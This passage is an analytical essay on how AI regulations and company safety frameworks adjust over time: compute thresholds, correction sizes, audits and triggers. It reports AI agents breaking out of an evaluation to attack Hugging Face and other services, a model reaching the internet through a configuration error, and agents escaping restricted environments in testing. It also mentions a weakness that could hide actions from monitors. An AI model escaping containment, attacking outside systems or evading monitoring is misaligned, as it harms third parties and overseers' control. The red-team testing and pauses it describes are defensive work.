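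The number of operations is a stand-in for what a model can do, and its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion adjustable values trained on 15 trillion fragments would take 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European limit.

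An H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If training uses 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 operations in about four weeks and 10^26 in about ten months. The 750 chips at the limit of the American remote-access rule would need about thirteen months to reach 10^25, so that rule and the European one set their thresholds at rather different levels.

Several techniques weaken the link between the number of operations used to train a model and the model's abilities. A reasoning model, for example, works through a problem at length before answering, and the operations it uses to do so do not count as training. Kolt and colleagues note that more computing power at run time has given models qualitatively new abilities. Two models trained with the same number of operations can therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how long they run.

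Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a large one. If the large model took 10^26 operations to train, the small one might gain many of the same abilities with a hundredth of that. Under the AI Act's preamble, operations spent on generating training data count toward a model's total, but a developer that distills a competitor's model may not know that number. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly included distilled models above a certain cost.

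A company can also start from an existing model and modify it. California adds the operations used for modification to those used for the original training. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original number of operations. If the original training used 3 × 10^25 operations, a company could use another 9 × 10^24 without taking on those duties, even if its changes made the model considerably more dangerous. The guidelines therefore create another threshold that companies have an incentive to stay below.

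### Who can move the number

The AI Act is hard to amend, but the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend this period by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, which reduces the benefit of staying just below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

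The federal government set its own reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As with chips, the fastest large change followed a change in aims rather than new evidence about the threshold.

Even a diligent regulator would have to revise a compute threshold often. At the growth rate that Kolt and colleagues report, the compute used in the largest training runs increases tenfold in about eighteen months. A threshold that at first covers only the leading developers soon covers many others, and raising it could exempt models that are still just as dangerous.

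### Avoidance or ordinary progress

Deliberate avoidance is recognisable when a change makes a product worse for its buyers and brings it just under a legal threshold. Nobody wanted an AI chip with slower data links for their own sake, and a Japanese driver gains little from 110 kilograms of extra metal. The A800, H800 and H20 chips were also made for a single regulated market.

Reasoning at run time and distillation seem different from redesigns meant to stay below a threshold. They make models more capable or cheaper to use, so developers had reason to adopt them even without a law. Modifying an existing model likewise saves the cost of training a new one. These techniques weaken the threshold whether or not anyone intends it, and a regulator who treated them as evasion would misunderstand why they spread.

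A cluster of models trained with just under 10^25 operations would be better evidence of avoidance, as bunching at weight thresholds was for Japanese cars. But the study of Japanese cars could use recorded weights for a whole market, while there are few large AI models and developers seldom publish their exact training compute. If an outside estimate of 8 × 10^24 could be wrong by a factor of two, it can't establish whether the model is below the threshold, let alone whether its developer kept it there on purpose.

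## Designing rules that settle

A regulator can choose how large its corrections are, when it makes them and which figures it relies on. Most choices that prevent one kind of instability make another problem worse. Correcting cautiously, for example, prevents over-correction but leaves the regulator further behind a technology that keeps changing.

### How much of an error to correct

The economist William Brainard worked out how uncertainty should affect the size of a correction in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967). Suppose the violation rate is 10 points above target. Each unit of correction lowers it by one point on average, but the true effect varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. After a correction of u, the expected squared error is

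(10 − u)² + 0.25u².

The first term comes from the error the regulator deliberately leaves uncorrected, and the second comes from uncertainty about the response. The sum is lowest at u = 10/1.25 = 8, or 80 percent of the full correction, where it is 20 compared with 25 for a full correction. In general, the best share is 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the effect divided by its average. If the standard deviation equals the average, the regulator should correct half the error.

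Uncertainty about the level of violations has no such effect, because it adds the same amount to the expected squared error whatever the regulator does. Alan Blinder, vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, later recommended Brainard's idea as a working habit of estimating the right change, making a smaller one, and watching what happens.

Uncertainty can justify a stronger response. Ulf Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that a central bank should respond more strongly when it is unsure how long inflation persists. A small example shows why. Suppose a correction of u points does u² of damage and reduces an error of 10 by u points. The remaining error does damage equal to its square this year, and again next year after being multiplied by p. If p is certainly 1, the best correction is 6.7 points. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its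 average is still 1, but the best correction rises to 7.5 points. Because damage grows with the square of the error, the chance that the error doubles adds more expected damage than the chance that it disappears removes.

A regulator of AI faces both kinds of uncertainty. It doesn't know how developers will respond, which favours small steps. It also doesn't know whether a harm will fade or spread, which favours large ones. Kolt and colleagues argue for early action because of this second uncertainty. They compare AI with a pandemic, where closing borders works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. The analogy is strongest for irreversible harms and weaker for those that a later rule could correct.

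Small steps also leave the regulator further behind when violations keep rising. In the earlier example of a steady rise, correcting half of the error each round instead of 80 percent would leave violations eight points above target instead of five.

### Faster figures and steadier figures

Shortening reporting lags is the least controversial improvement, since it lets regulators respond more strongly without destabilizing the system. Liu proposes standard reports on where companies deploy robots and which tasks the robots take over, so that governments don't have to wait for employment statistics. Faster reporting costs money, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models during research adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work uses.

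Early figures also tend to be rougher, and a regulator that reacts to every random rise will disturb a system that had settled. Averaging several readings helps, but it reintroduces old information. The table is for a regulator that revises its rule every round, using the average of its latest readings.

| Readings in the average | Random error compared with one reading | Highest stable loop gain |
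|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 71% | 2 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.17 |
| 12 | 29% | 0.41 |

When the regulator averages n readings, the loop is stable only if the gain is below n(1 − cos(π/n)). Averaging two readings leaves this limit at 2, the same as for a single reading, but it lowers the gain at which the loop starts to overshoot from 1 to 0.34.

A smaller gain also filters out random error. If each reading has an independent error, the true violation rate eventually fluctuates by √(g/(2 − g)) times the size of the error, which is 82 percent for g = 0.8 and 33 percent for g = 0.2. A third possibility is to revise less often. If taxpayers respond quickly, an authority that revises once a year can average twelve monthly readings without lowering the limit on the gain, because all twelve show the effect of its last revision.

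### Levels, dates and triggers

A rule with only two settings can flip back and forth when the outcome is close to the trigger. Suppose the true violation rate is 10 percent and the rate measured each year has a standard deviation of one point. If the rule tightens above 10 and loosens below 10, chance alone will change it about every other year. If it tightens above 12 and loosens below 8, that will happen about once in 44 years. The European carbon reserve has separate levels like these for withdrawing and releasing allowances.

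One drawback of the gap between the levels is that violations can stay at 11.9 percent indefinitely. Separate levels also don't end a cycle that the rule itself causes. If violations rise by a point a year under the loose setting and fall by a point a year under the strict one, the rule will still alternate between the two settings, but it will switch only every four years and violations will swing more widely.

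Scheduled reviews give behaviour time to settle and weaken the ratchet effect, since a firm keeps the benefit of an improvement until the next review. For this reason, British regulators capped the prices of privatised utilities for several years at a time. In August 1994, the electricity regulator set new price caps for the regional distribution companies. The following March, a takeover battle showed how much one of them could afford to promise its shareholders, and the regulator reopened the caps before they took effect. He had good grounds to think that the caps were too generous, but every utility learned that its own caps might be changed before the scheduled review.

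A trigger fixed in advance removes the delay caused by officials arguing about whether to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices fall by a set amount, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. American exchanges halted trading this way four times in March 2020, for fifteen minutes each time.

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. A fall of 5 percent stopped trading for fifteen minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day. The market reached both levels on the first trading day and again on the fourth, after which the authorities suspended the scheme. Many observers blamed investors who sold early because they were afraid of being locked in. The two levels were so close together that the first halt served as a warning of the second. American exchanges set theirs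 further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 percent. If AI developers saw a regulatory trigger coming, they could similarly rush to finish a training run first.

### Planned adaptation and its record

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for American health, safety and environmental programmes that were designed to revise their rules when relevant knowledge appeared and that took steps to produce that knowledge. They found few programmes that did both.

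The limits on fine particles in the air are one of the better examples of scheduled review. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review them every five years, and after a disputed revision in 1997 Congress funded a large research programme on the particles' health effects. The reviews have still been late. The agency completed them in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, at intervals of ten, nine, six and eight years, and lawsuits forced some of the decisions. A legal deadline can therefore prompt a review that might otherwise never have happened, but it doesn't determine the lag between reviews.

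In American air safety, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot make rules. The Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules and must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American airliner killed more than one passenger. That record can't be credited to this division of roles alone, because aircraft also improved and airlines have their own strong reasons to avoid crashes.

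The period ended when a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the aviation authority's own data contained 15,214 cases of helicopters and aeroplanes coming close to each other near the airport in little more than three years. Nobody had set a level at which someone had to act on those data.

### Graduated duties and random audits

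Bunching below a threshold depends on the size of the step. In the earlier example, a licence cost 10 million once a machine scored 100, and each point of performance was worth 2 million in sales. Suppose the regulator instead charges 1 million for each point from 100 upwards, to a maximum of 10 million. Giving up a point now saves 1 million but loses 2 million in sales, so no maker slows its machine down. Graduated charges prevent bunching as long as they rise more slowly than the value of what the firm would give up to avoid them.

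The AI Act has only one large step of this kind for general-purpose models, at 10^25 operations. A legislature could spread the duties over several steps, for example by requiring deeper outside testing as training compute increases. But each step needs its own definition, developers can redesign models to stay below it, and some duties, such as reporting an incident, are hard to divide.

Random audits deal with two other problems. An inspectorate that commits to a fixed audit rate stops the cycle in which enforcement and violation follow each other, and a random sample shows how much the ordinary figures miss. However, random audits also require inspectors to spend much of their time on firms that comply.

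The best evidence comes from *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), which reports an experiment run with the Danish tax authority. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of about 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to some people in both groups. Both the audits and the letters raised the income that people reported themselves, but had little effect on income that employers and banks had already reported, because people hardly ever hid it. Independent reporting had therefore already achieved most of what an audit could. For AI models, random timing is less useful if the model can detect the test.

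### What a simple rule cannot hold steady

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a general limit on regulation, which he called the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of different states something can take. Suppose that under any single response, different kinds of problem lead to different outcomes. A regulator that faces twelve kinds of problem and has three responses will then get at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. To hold the outcome constant, it needs as many responses as there are kinds of problem.

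The audit loop has one adjustable number, so it can hold only one quantity at its target. Suppose two industries respond equally to audits, with b = 2, but without audits 20 percent of firms in the first and 30 percent in the second violate the rule. A common rate of 7.5 audits per hundred firms brings the average to the target of 10 percent, but the industries stay at 5 and 15 percent. To bring both to 10 percent, the authority needs a separate audit rate for each.

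The law does not always require detailed rules, because it has a condition that a blunt measure can escape. A developer that cuts its training computers off from the internet blocks many kinds of attack in the same way, without having to tell them apart. The measure needs little variety, though it also blocks harmless uses. To be more selective, the regulator has to be able to distinguish the cases and have a response for each.

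Paz suggests testing rules in simulations before adopting them, which could reveal, with little effort, a response that the regulator overlooked. But a simulated firm can only get around a rule in ways its programmer has thought of.

### How AI rules provide for their own revision

AI laws now collect information about incidents faster than they use it to change rules.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Regular review |
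|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Act as adopted has the Commission reconsider the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year |
| California's frontier AI law | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A state department recommends new definitions every year, and the legislature decides |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Mainly through the legislature |

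These deadlines shorten only part of the lag. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have covered the two months when OpenAI's engineers had seen strange traffic but not understood it. None of the three laws specifies how many reports, or which kind, would require anyone to revise a rule. NIST's voluntary risk framework does not include incident reporting. Kolt and colleagues note that NIST calls it a "living document" and promises regular reviews with public comment.

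Companies revise their own rules more often. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months and assesses the framework at least once a year. It also has to revise a report if later training changes what a model can do. This last provision is the most useful for a fast-changing technology because it applies whenever a model's abilities change, instead of on a set date.

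Outside auditors could check such reports. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The assessors improve the measurement, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop.

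Some company rules also respond to what competitors do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's pledge to pause now depends on its lead over competitors.

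Such clauses add positive feedback, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. Suppose each of two developers weakens its safeguards by 0.8 units for every unit the other cuts. If the first cuts its safeguards by one unit for some outside reason, the second cuts by 0.8, the first by another 0.64, and so on. The first ends up about 2.8 units lower and the second about 2.2. If each fully matched the other's cuts, the decline would never stop.

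OpenAI's clause sets four conditions on any adjustment. The company must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. If every developer followed the last condition, none could be the first to drop below the others. But one developer without such a rule could still lead the rest to lower their protections to just above its own.

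Positive feedback can also raise standards. The pledge that OpenAI's Altman made in September matched one that Anthropic had just made, though only in part if thezvi is right about the terms.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI stopped and restarted some of its training twice between July and October 2026. This was on–off control, like a thermostat's, except that the company deciding when to stop the training also wanted it to continue.

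In the first episode, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An earlier repair had also failed. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI rebuilt a service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

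OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with internet access on its research computers, then decided case by case what could resume. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful actions) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because the incident and the finding about Astra came so close together, outsiders can't tell which would have been enough to prompt the pauses.

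During the pause, OpenAI isolated its research computers more strictly and extended its monitoring, which had covered only the work it considered riskiest. It also expects staff to pause an activity if the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its safety framework, a revision prompted by events rather than by a schedule.

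The new rule soon applied to a real incident. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days.

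| | July incident | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | A week after the attack ended, and two months after the first odd traffic | 15 minutes |
| What was paused | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run until 28 August | Training of the most capable models, until 1 October |
| Main changes before restart | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, a 30-minute rule for alarms | Attempted break-outs, repairs, no internet access, better shutdown |

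Before the second restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped to the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws and found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This testing was a better basis for a restart than a period without incidents, because it directly checked whether agents could escape.

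Outsiders have confirmed little of it. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

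The two incidents differed, so their detection times are not strictly comparable. Still, the slowest part of the loop seems to have moved from noticing a breach to stopping it. OpenAI has since built a central system to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this system halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time needed to reach the decision.

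The restarts did not have to meet any published threshold. In August, OpenAI said that it wanted more evidence of alignment before its largest run, but it did not say how much. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. The people who decide are therefore close to those who lose out from waiting.

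The two episodes, both in one company, show that a leading developer could stop for a few weeks and start again while the press, governments and competitors were watching. They can't show whether pauses make breaches rarer, because the models and the monitoring both changed between the two episodes, and wider monitoring finds breaches that would earlier have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by 18 November, describes pauses and a safety review before each new stage as part of how the company paces development. Anthropic went further that month and postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security work fell behind.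 Engineers call this feedforward, which means acting on a forecast instead of an error. It avoids the detection lag, but outsiders have no error to look at when they judge whether six weeks is too long or too short.

### Objections to rules that change

Lawyers object that people must be able to know what the law requires before they act. A company that spends a year training a model under one rule has reason to complain if another applies when it finishes. Regulators can best meet this objection by publishing how the rule will change, applying changes only to later conduct and allowing time to adjust. A published formula can offer more certainty than a rule that looks permanent. Nvidia had no formula from which to predict the sudden changes in the licensing of its H20 chip. But a formula helps only firms that can predict the figures that go into it.

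Another worry is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Every review gives companies another chance to lobby, and they usually have more at stake than anyone else involved. Fixed rules don't solve this, since companies can lobby just as well to keep an outdated rule. It helps if one body measures and another decides, as in air safety, and if scheduled changes take effect unless someone openly stops them. These safeguards can still fail. The Commission moved to postpone the correction for plug-in hybrids even though the law set a date for it and millions of readings supported it.

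The objection about investment is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a plant costs 100 and will earn 150 if the rules stay as they are or 70 if they tighten. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the firm will know which one applies in a year. Building now brings an average profit of 10. If the firm waits, it will build only if the rules stay the same, so it has an even chance of making a profit of 50. That averages 25, which is worth about 23 today at 10 percent interest. The firm therefore waits, although building now would be profitable on average.

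Now suppose the law limits how far a single revision can go, so that the plant would still earn 105 under the tighter rule. Building now brings 27.5 on average and waiting brings 25, so the firm builds. The limit also keeps the feedback gain low, which protects against over-correction. But it prevents the regulator from making a large change at once when a sudden danger requires one. The law can provide an emergency power, but this restores some of the uncertainty that the limit removed, and firms will watch how often the regulator uses it.
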